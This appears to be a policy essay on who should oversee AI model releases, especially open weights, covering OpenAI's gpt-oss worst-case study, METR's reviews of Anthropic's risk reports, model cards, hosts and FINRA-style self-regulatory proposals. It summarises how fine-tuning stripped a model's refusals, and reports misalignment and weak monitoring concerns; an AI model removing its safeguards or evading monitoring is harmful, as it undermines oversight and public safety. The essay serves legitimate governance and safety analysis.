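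Holding a model's weights doesn't reveal how it will behave. A Chinese open-weight model, for example, could contain a harmful behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. The Pentagon would need to test any model it ran. The office that wants to use a weapon shouldn't be the only one to test it, which is why Congress created an independent testing office inside the Pentagon in 1983. In May 2025 the defense secretary cut that office's staff by about half.

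Congress is better placed than Anthropic or the Pentagon to set limits on military use, with courts and cleared inspectors checking that the military obeys them. Letting Anthropic's terms decide would have a private company make part of American military policy, while the Pentagon would be overseeing itself if it decided alone. Private bodies can't do much here, because outsiders rarely have access to the evidence. A company should still be free to refuse a contract, and the Pentagon can then buy from someone else. A supply-chain designation seems a poor way to settle such a dispute, since it punishes the supplier without making any model safer.

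### The five sectors compared

| Sector | Does the harm pass through a regulated organization? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Who has the relevant knowledge? | Does oversight need secrecy? | Best division of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Usually | Partly; a hospital can drop a tool but can't reverse every injury | Doctors, hospitals, device makers, FDA | Little, beyond patient records and trade secrets | FDA for devices, accreditors for hospital use, central tests for shared errors |
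| Finance | Yes | Mostly, with money | Banks and their examiners | Little, beyond customer records | Bank regulators, with some central testing |
| Biology | No | No | Biologists, DNA companies, intelligence agencies | Yes, for threats and some methods | Government tests of weights, compulsory DNA screening, nonprofit screening tools |
| Cybersecurity and electricity | The target is regulated, but not the attacker | Often, though damaged equipment can take months to replace | AI developers, security firms, utilities, intelligence agencies | Yes, until users have fixed the flaws | Government tests of weights, FERC and NERC rules for utilities |
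| Defense | The military is the user | Often not | The military, contractors, intelligence agencies | Yes | Pentagon holds and tests weights, Congress sets limits |

The second column matters most for open weights. A bank regulator keeps most of its power after a developer publishes a model's weights, but an overseer in biology has to act before publication.

The hospital model belongs in both the health care and biology rows, and today neither set of rules would stop its release. FDA would get involved only if someone sold the model for a medical purpose, and it would then review the finished device. That device might have filters that block laboratory virology, so it could pass every FDA test while the published weights, which have no filters, remained dangerous. FDA clearance, though good evidence that hospitals could use the device, would not be evidence that the public should have the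 weights. No biology rule requires anyone to run the virology test, and the export rules may stop applying once the weights are public.

If FDA approved the device and biologists objected to publishing the weights, both decisions could stand. The Joint Commission could check the security of hospitals that received the weights privately, while the company tried retraining the model without text about laboratory virology. If the retrained model scored low on the virology test, even after fine-tuning, the company could publish it. Until then, the biology decision should determine who gets the weights, because a mistaken release can't be reversed. This would mainly burden small clinics and researchers who couldn't meet the security conditions, but they could use the device or a monitored online version instead.

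## Voluntary oversight by companies, evaluators and hosts

Nothing in health care or biology law would stop the hospital company from publishing its weights, so for now the company decides. It may have promised to take certain steps first, and evaluators and hosts may have some influence, but neither can overrule it.

### What each body can see, require and refuse

The developer can examine a model most closely because it has the weights, the training data and the people who built it. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A committee of OpenAI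 staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders.

These frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish one and follow it. But each company still writes its own framework and picks its own limits. The law also uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations, so it leaves out developers that trained capable models with less computation.

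Companies compare their methods through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. It publishes guidance on testing and helps members warn one another about threats, but it doesn't approve or block releases. The leading labs are also planning a standards body.

Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, work under agreements with developers that determine what they can see. Benchmark organizations, such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, mostly test models that customers can already use. Open weights make their work easier because anyone can test a published model without permission.

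| Body | What it can see before release | What it can require | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | Anything, of its own staff | To publish the weights |
| Frontier Model Forum | What its members share | Very little | To recommend a practice |
| Independent evaluator | What the developer agrees to show | What the agreement gives it | To take part, or to endorse the result |
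| Benchmark organization | Usually nothing | Nothing | To reveal its questions |
| Host | Usually nothing | Its own terms, such as documentation or a login | To carry the files |

### OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss

Few developers have documented a release decision as fully as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, two open-weight models it published on August 5, 2025. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and can run on a single data-center chip. It is about as close as any real model to the hospital model in the test case. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it nearly matched the company's closed model o3 on a test of realistic health conversations and scored above the average human on a set of virology troubleshooting questions.

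OpenAI first tested the model in the form it planned to release, and found it below High in all three categories. That was only modestly reassuring, since anyone could change the weights after release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had a computing budget in the millions of dollars and could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, trained separate versions for biology and hacking, and compared these with the best open models of the time and with o3, which OpenAI had already judged below High.

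The refusals were easy to remove, and the altered model refused almost nothing while remaining about as capable as before. It was harder to give the model new skills. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the others, and it was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1. The extra training in hacking barely helped. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided, though open models have since broken into networks of this general kind in AISI's tests.

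METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang checked the method as outside reviewers. They read an early draft of the study, received unpublished details about the training, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations but had no vote on the release. OpenAI acted on 11 of the recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. It made some substantial changes, adding a test of laboratory troubleshooting with material that wasn't available online and replacing an outdated virology test. It declined to rerun every test with a method that lets the model make several attempts and keep the best, because it expected little improvement.

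The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High. OpenAI then asked whether publishing it would give people much more biological help than other open models did. At first the company compared it mainly with DeepSeek-R1. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the work, and gpt-oss no longer stood out from other open models. Altman had postponed the release that July to allow more safety tests, so the process could slow a launch. But the Chinese releases in the same weeks also made the launch easier to justify. Wallace and colleagues therefore warned developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

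The study's errors probably run in both directions. OpenAI didn't give the Chinese models the same extra training, so it may have exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over them, but an attacker with better data or tools might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. None of the tests involved novices working in a laboratory with the model's help, which is what the definition of High concerns. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in the model's training data, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Reducing the material evidently did little, whereas *Deep Ignorance* reported better results from removing it.

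The release looks reasonable given the evidence OpenAI had. It's less clear what the company would have done if the altered model had reached High. The framework requires a High model to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and no safeguard known in 2025 could reliably withstand an attacker who had the weights. By then OpenAI had promised developers an open model and used 2.1 million chip-hours to train it. It would presumably have had to keep the model closed, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to.

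### The advantages of leaving it to private bodies

The gpt-oss study illustrates the value of private expertise. OpenAI attacked its own model using its best training methods, which few outsiders could match. The reviewers understood the work well enough to find real weaknesses in it. A government office could supervise a study like this, but CAISI would struggle to hire the people to run one.

Private bodies can also change their tests quickly. OpenAI replaced its outdated virology test before the launch, without a formal proposal or a comment period. A developer that sees a worrying result can postpone a release the same day.

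Evaluators and hosts can oversee foreign models as well as American ones. A benchmark organization in California can test Qwen as easily as gpt-oss, and Hugging Face can apply the same rules to Alibaba's uploads as to Meta's.

Voluntary oversight also avoids the problem that worried Loesel, that officials would use their power over releases to influence what models say. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's politics can find another. This is valuable if the evaluator is biased, but it is dangerous because the developer can also replace an evaluator whose assessment of the model is correct.

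### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing so fast. Anthropic instead offered regular public risk reports, some of them reviewed externally.

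Critics thought the company had abandoned its promise once keeping it became expensive. In November, a statement organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organizers cited the February decision as one of their reasons.

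Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but it counts against relying on voluntary oversight. If stopping alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage, someone has to be able to stop all the companies. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness. Since April 2025, it has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The argument is also much weaker for publishing weights than for training. A developer that keeps a dangerous model closed may lose users to an open competitor, but it can still study the model, sell access to it and continue research at the frontier.

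Anthropic can still pause training without a prior commitment to do so. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company set the length of the delay itself and can end it.

### Evaluators who depend on the developer for access

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows that an outside evaluator can learn a lot about a model but still depends partly on the developer. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested it over the internet on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR would have had to write harder tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and it relied partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

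Reviewing a company's arguments can reveal more than testing its model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey it used as part of its evidence. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic's report came out. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

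The next review dealt with misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

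METR based this "relatively lightweight" review entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and, to its credit, did neither. But readers can't know how many other reviews a developer has vetoed unless the evaluator is free to tell them.

Anthropic has since given METR better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic explains that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some details would help malicious actors and others are commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the details and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in its offices with access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their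 conclusions.

The first results came out on November 5. METR concluded that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was able to publish this finding even though it was awkward for Anthropic. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

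Trade secrets would be a weaker excuse for withholding a model from evaluators if the company was about to publish its weights. It could give an evaluator the complete model a month early without revealing anything it meant to keep secret, apart from its training data and methods.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to step aside.

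Gyges is right that METR has none of a bank examiner's powers and can only publish its findings or stop working with a company. But METR has publicly criticized Anthropic, even when Anthropic could have vetoed the criticism, so the evidence that METR's ties have softened its findings is weak. METR has never claimed to be an auditor, and much of the trouble comes from other people treating it as one.

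Experiments in other industries suggest that auditors go easier on companies that pay them. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Their dependence on access is harder to remove. An evaluator whose reputation rests on seeing inside one company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Irene Solaiman, who runs policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a second group can repeat a test, a lenient evaluation is easier to detect. Open weights make it easy for other groups to repeat tests, but only after the model is released.

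### Companies that don't take part

The four companies that joined the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models did not take part. American companies have also signed a White House accord, though signing is optional. Anthropic writes that the companies pledged in it to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

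Voluntary restraint may not be enough for open weights even if most developers participate, because a single release makes a model available to everyone. Suppose ten developers each build a model with the same dangerous skill, and each has a 90% chance of withholding the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten withhold them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Voluntary restraint works much better for closed models, because a careful company protects the public from misuse of its own model whatever the other nine do.

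### Model cards and licenses

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can influence users mainly through a model card, which describes the model and its risks, and a license, which sets the legal terms of use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026.

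| What the developer provided | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of some kind | 99.6% |
| An explicit license | 85.0% |
| Safety information | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable uses | 21.2% |

The figure for safety information is less impressive than it looks, because the information is often little more than a warning that the model may produce harmful content. Developers rarely explain what they tested or how the safeguards failed. Popular models weren't documented any better than obscure ones, so users don't seem to be rewarding good documentation.

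Of these models, 61.4% came with permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0, which give everyone broad rights to use, change and share them. Chae and colleagues argue that such a license leaves no legal room for a separate policy against dangerous uses. A custom license can include restrictions, as Meta's does, but it may be hard to enforce. Courts may decide that nobody owns copyright in model weights, and American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that users never clearly accepted. The developer also has to discover the violation, which is nearly impossible if the model runs on a private computer. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a short usage policy that asks people only to obey existing law.

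Documentation also gets worse as people modify and republish a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family trees of models on Hugging Face and found that model cards tend to get shorter with each generation and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licenses tend to become more permissive, often in violation of the original terms. A warning about the hospital model's virology score could therefore disappear within a generation or two. Even a faithful copy of the original card could be inaccurate, because fine-tuning can change the behavior it describes. Chae and colleagues suggest digitally signed cards and records of a model's ancestry that hosts would pass on automatically. That seems worth doing, since it would burden developers very little and wouldn't restrict anyone's use of the weights.

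### What hosts can refuse

Hosts have more power than evaluators because they control distribution, which developers want. Hugging Face can require users to log in and accept terms before they download a model, and it can also remove the model. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, though copies remained available elsewhere.

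A larger test came in May 2025, when Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of those models to Hugging Face. The ban probably still reduced casual use, but a ban by one host clearly restricts access much less than a rule that covers all the large hosts. Civitai was also under pressure from payment companies and seems to have acted mainly to avoid losing their services. Those companies are unlikely to know or care how a model scores on a virology test.

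Chae and colleagues propose that hosts do more, such as showing safety information before a download, promoting well-documented models and delisting models that people repeatedly misuse. But delisting a model after repeated misuse would be too late if the model helped people make viruses.

### The hospital model under voluntary oversight

A careful hospital company could follow OpenAI's example by retraining the model to be as good at virology as possible, asking SecureBio to repeat the tests, and comparing the results with the latest Chinese open models. It could go further by testing whether novices do better in a laboratory with the model's help, and by agreeing in advance not to publish the weights if the outside evaluators objected. If the results were bad, it could keep the weights off the internet and still serve hospitals. All of this could happen faster than most government procedures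 allow, and probably with better experts. But a company short of money could skip every step, upload the weights with a one-line warning, and turn to another host if Hugging Face removed them. The public might then first hear about the virology score from a benchmark organization that downloaded the model after its release.

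## Private bodies under government supervision

Voluntary oversight can produce good tests, but nobody can stop a company that skips them. A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) would keep the private experts but add compulsory membership and a government agency that can overrule them. In 2026 this became one of the most popular ideas in American AI policy. Most supporters cite the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers.

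### How FINRA works

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has governed financial markets partly through private bodies since 1934. Mark Thomas, a recent graduate of Harvard Law School, explains FINRA's role in two articles from 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* in April and *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* in July. It works roughly like this:

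1. Every brokerage firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities. It has more than 3,000 member firms.
2. The industry pays for FINRA through fees. Its budget is $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.
3. A board makes the main decisions. Twelve of its governors represent the public and have no material business ties to member firms, and ten come from the industry. The SEC requires an independent majority.
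4. FINRA writes the rules and the SEC approves them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and approval first, which often takes a few months.
5. FINRA's staff monitor and examine the firms and investigate suspected violations.
6. If a firm has broken the rules, FINRA can fine it, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently.
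7. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Compulsory membership is the most important part. A broker that dislikes FINRA's rules can't switch to a more lenient regulator, and a permanent ban puts it out of business. METR has nothing like this power over an AI developer.

### Thomas's first design for AI

In April, Thomas argued that AI has much the same problems that led Congress to choose this model for finance: insiders have most of the knowledge, products change faster than laws, and a company that spends more on safety loses ground to competitors that spend less. He wanted Congress to create a new agency and require every developer above certain thresholds for computing, revenue and research spending to join an SRO. The Frontier Model Forum, which the largest developers already belong to, would become that SRO.

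Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set limit on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to run further tests before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to reduce the risk or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the developer.

Suspension can't undo the release of weights, so a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for open models would depend almost entirely on tests done before release, and on hearing about planned releases early enough for those tests.

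Thomas also expects an SRO to keep up with the technology, because it could update its tests immediately and the agency could object later. That would be a big advantage when open models match closed ones within two to seven months. But the electricity industry's SRO took more than four years to turn an order from its supervisor into a rule that power companies had to follow.

### The proposals of June and July 2026

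Within three months, much more powerful organizations were proposing something similar. In June, Google published a framework for federal oversight through a body called FARO, which would copy FINRA's structure. According to Thomas, Google wanted the rules to cover foreign models too. In the long run, each country would test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan on July 14. A board of independent technical experts would review models, with the industry funding it and the federal government supervising it. It would develop its tests with government agencies and national laboratories. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, notes that the plan was praised by both Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who are usually bitter rivals.

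*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes how Google's review would work. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

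Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The proposal was meant to satisfy Wall Street firms worried about hacking and AI companies frustrated by the government's improvised restrictions in June. The report didn't specify what the body would test, who would fund it or how much the SEC would do. The SEC is an odd choice because it knows a lot about supervising SROs but very little about viruses or hacking.

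Anthropic wanted something closer to mandatory certification, with the binding tests and blocking power that Amodei had endorsed in June. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) finds that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all supported independent testing and a US-led body, but disagreed about the US government's role.

A self-regulatory organization gives developers a share of the power to write and enforce the rules, while a certification law can treat them only as applicants. Certification gives the industry fewer chances to weaken the rules, but the government needs enough experts to write good ones. Either system could work for open weights if models were checked before their weights were published.

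### What became of the plans

The administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for developers of the most advanced models, but The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that the order had not gone ahead. Bessent remained influential, and in September Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* that he was a candidate for the White House's top AI job.

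A week earlier, on September 14, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. It was the third time in three days that he had pushed back against calls for AI safety rules, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). His posts rejected new controls in general, so they don't show what he thought of an SRO. But *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) relays a report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised him against the idea.

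The day after Trump's post, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By late September the companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

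Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft order didn't win enough support inside the administration. Nobody had explained how the new body would enforce anything.

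Without a government supervisor or compulsory membership, a private oversight body is a trade association with more ambitious plans than most. Its common tests could still make companies' results easier to compare, and certified auditors would be an improvement on auditors that nobody has checked. But a developer could refuse to join, or leave after failing a test.

The White House has supported some self-regulation. By mid-October, it and several leading developers had released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees it as a path toward a self-regulatory standard and in many ways a positive step, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. Later that month, in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose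 how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that a task force under Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

| Proposal | Government supervisor | Board | Funding | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | New agency | A seat for each member, plus independent directors | Fees from AI developers | Thomas revised it in July |
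| Google and Hassabis | Federal government | Independent technical experts, in Hassabis's version | Industry | Inspired the developers' own plan |
| Bessent | SEC, according to Bloomberg | Undecided in July | Undecided in July | Draft executive order stalled |
| Thomas, July | New office built from part of CAISI | Independent majority, with elected industry members | Charge on computing providers | Still needs a law |
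| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | None | Not public in September | Not public in September | Launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |

The three main bills before Congress in early December are closer to Anthropic's position than to Thomas's, because each would let the government itself block dangerous models. A regulator in the Commerce Department could later supervise a self-regulatory organization, but it would need a law requiring developers to join.

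Thomas suggests that the president could start without Congress by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The act lets companies cooperate on national security needs, and it would protect the developers from antitrust claims. The developers would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and federal agencies would buy only from developers that followed them. This would be a good way to try out the tests, but it would have little effect on a company that didn't sell to the government.

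### Who controls the board

Thomas's April design gave every member firm a seat on the board. By July he had decided that firms should elect a smaller number of industry governors, and that independent governors should outnumber them by two or three. An SRO for AI might have only a dozen members, but if each had a seat, an independent majority of two would require a board of 26. That is too many people to debate a technical question such as the design of a virology test. An elected governor would also find it harder to push for rules that helped one company.

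FINRA's board has 12 public governors and ten industry governors. This majority of two is not much protection, because the industry governors can win a vote with the support of only two public governors. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest and stop putting public priorities first.

Thomas's method of choosing independent governors could make this worse. A candidate would need the support of a majority of the sitting independent governors and a majority of the industry governors. With ten industry governors, any five could block a candidate they thought too strict. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, which is reasonable, but companies shouldn't be able to veto the people who oversee them. They could comment publicly on candidates instead.

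The government's influence over the board is just as controversial. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* let the president remove the leaders of most independent agencies at will, so Thomas relies on the private board for independence. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The supervisor could veto candidates but wouldn't have to approve each one.

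In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) says that under the Treasury's version of the plan, the new body would report to a Treasury official whom the president could fire. He prefers a standards board like the one that writes international accounting rules. That board's members work full-time, give up their ties to companies and draw salaries from a foundation they don't control. Government regulators can veto appointments but have no say over the standards, and outside auditors check that companies follow them.

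This protects the standards from politicians better than Thomas's design does, but accounting standards have force largely because governments require companies to use them. A government that distrusted an independent AI board could refuse to make its standards binding. Thomas accepts more political risk in return for legal power. In his design, every rule would need the government supervisor's approval. The supervisor could also order the SRO to propose a rule by a deadline, and could write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate.

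He would limit these powers to subjects listed in the law, and require public comment, stated reasons and a right to go to court. Those limits are essential because the supervisor would be part of CAISI, and the White House removed one CAISI director in 2026 after four days. A president would find it hard to fire the SRO's board, but could appoint a supervisor who refused to approve its rules.

### Who pays

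Private funding is one of the main attractions of an SRO. Thomas assumes that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. Employing 200 of them would cost $200 million, more than twice what IFP thinks CAISI needs for all its work. Thomas admits that Congress could give a government agency the same hiring powers and industry funding, but thinks it never would. The example of Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that a public body can hire good people for less, so he may be overstating the difference.

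Nguyen and colleagues worry that industry funding will corrupt the standards, and compare it to bond issuers paying credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but no industry money could fund the definition of "safe". Specialist institutions would carry out the evaluations separately, perhaps with defense researchers at RAND working alongside a civil-rights nonprofit such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

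The credit-rating comparison is a little unfair to an SRO, because a bond issuer that disliked a rating could hire another agency, whereas a member of a compulsory SRO must keep paying it regardless of what it decides. The criticism applies better to evaluators chosen by the developers themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes to remedy that problem with an independent organization that would accredit evaluators and fund their work.

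Even so, a small SRO would depend heavily on each member. If a dozen developers shared the cost equally, each would provide about 8% of the budget, compared with about 0.03% if FINRA's 3,000 firms did the same. In July, Thomas replaced developers' fees with a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. A 0.2% charge would raise $200 million on every $100 billion of sales. The law would set upper and lower limits, so a developer couldn't threaten to cut off the money. At that rate, universities and small companies that rent chips would pay only slightly more.

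Funding doesn't guarantee evaluators access to models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that evaluators now get access at a company's discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. They want developers to commit to several years of funding and access together, including access to models the developers use only internally. Thomas would make these commitments compulsory for members, which seems safer than a contract a company might decline to renew.

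### Why open weights get separate rules

Thomas's July design treats open-weight models differently. The government supervisor, not the SRO, would set the rules for companies that deploy them, and those companies would have no part in running the SRO. Foreign developers would have to follow the SRO's rules for closed models but couldn't vote on them or sit on the board. The supervisor could also keep a registry of approved open-weight models, which would work like this:

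1. The government pays to test an open-weight model against the requirements for American models.
2. If the model passes, it goes on the registry. If it fails, someone can propose a fix and pay for another test.
3. A business in the United States can deploy only registered models.
4. The business has to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it hasn't fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

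Thomas gives good reasons for putting the cost on the government and on deployers. A developer that gives its weights away has little incentive to pay for American tests, and a Chinese developer's staff couldn't get the security clearances needed for some of them. Another strong reason to keep the SRO out of it is that most of its members would sell access to closed models, which compete with very cheap open-weight models. Thomas argues that members will enforce the rules because they want their rivals scrutinized. That motive helps when both developers are closed, but it would create a serious conflict of interest if members wrote the rules for free competitors.

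The registry would mostly affect businesses. Thomas admits that determined individuals could still get foreign models, but argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. That is probably true of harms like bad loans or leaked records, but the argument is much less convincing for biological weapons, because someone planning an attack wouldn't check the registry.

Testing could also be expensive. If 30 notable open-weight models came out in a year and each evaluation cost $1 million, the total would be twice CAISI's 2026 budget. Testing every modified copy would be impossible, because Qwen alone has more than 200,000 derivatives. The declaration about fine-tuning is a sensible substitute, but a hospital could weaken a model's safeguards by accident and truthfully declare that it hadn't meant to.

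For foreign developers and one-off releases, the July design largely concedes that an SRO suits only closed models. FINRA's methods depend on a continuing relationship in which a firm will face another examination and could lose its right to do business. A company that publishes one model and plans no others has much less to lose.

But an SRO could work well for a large American developer that sometimes publishes weights. OpenAI, for example, will want to release many more models, and a penalty from an SRO would affect all of them. Thomas would require members' models to pass safety tests before deployment, even for internal use. The law should state that publishing weights counts as deployment. The supervisor should also write the tests for published models, because those tests have to be designed on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards.

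The membership threshold would also leave out small companies that train efficient models. Thomas would start with developers that have trained a model using at least 10²⁶ operations, and DeepSeek-V3 needed about a thirtieth of that. The supervisor could designate other companies case by case, but only if they had clearly organized themselves to avoid the rules. Thomas wants to replace the threshold with a test of capability eventually, and that change is urgent for open weights.

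### Competing private regulators

An SRO normally has no competitors. In 2019, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which several private regulators would compete. The government would decide what level of risk is acceptable and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of them but could choose which. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the license of any that were too lenient.

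Competition among private regulators could encourage cheaper and better tests. But developers might choose the regulator most likely to approve their models, and the government would struggle to notice lax oversight when the disasters it should prevent are rare. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the annual chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000, while a lax one allows one in 100. Over ten years, the strict regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 90% chance. The government would usually see no difference between them until a catastrophe occurred.

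The government could rerun the regulators' tests to find out which regulators were lax. But Thomas points out that it would then need nearly as much expertise as they have. He thinks a single self-regulatory organization could do the tests directly, or could hire auditors and check that they had followed set procedures. He seems right about the risks that make people want to control weights. Competing regulators make more sense for harms that happen often enough to be counted, such as errors in medical advice.

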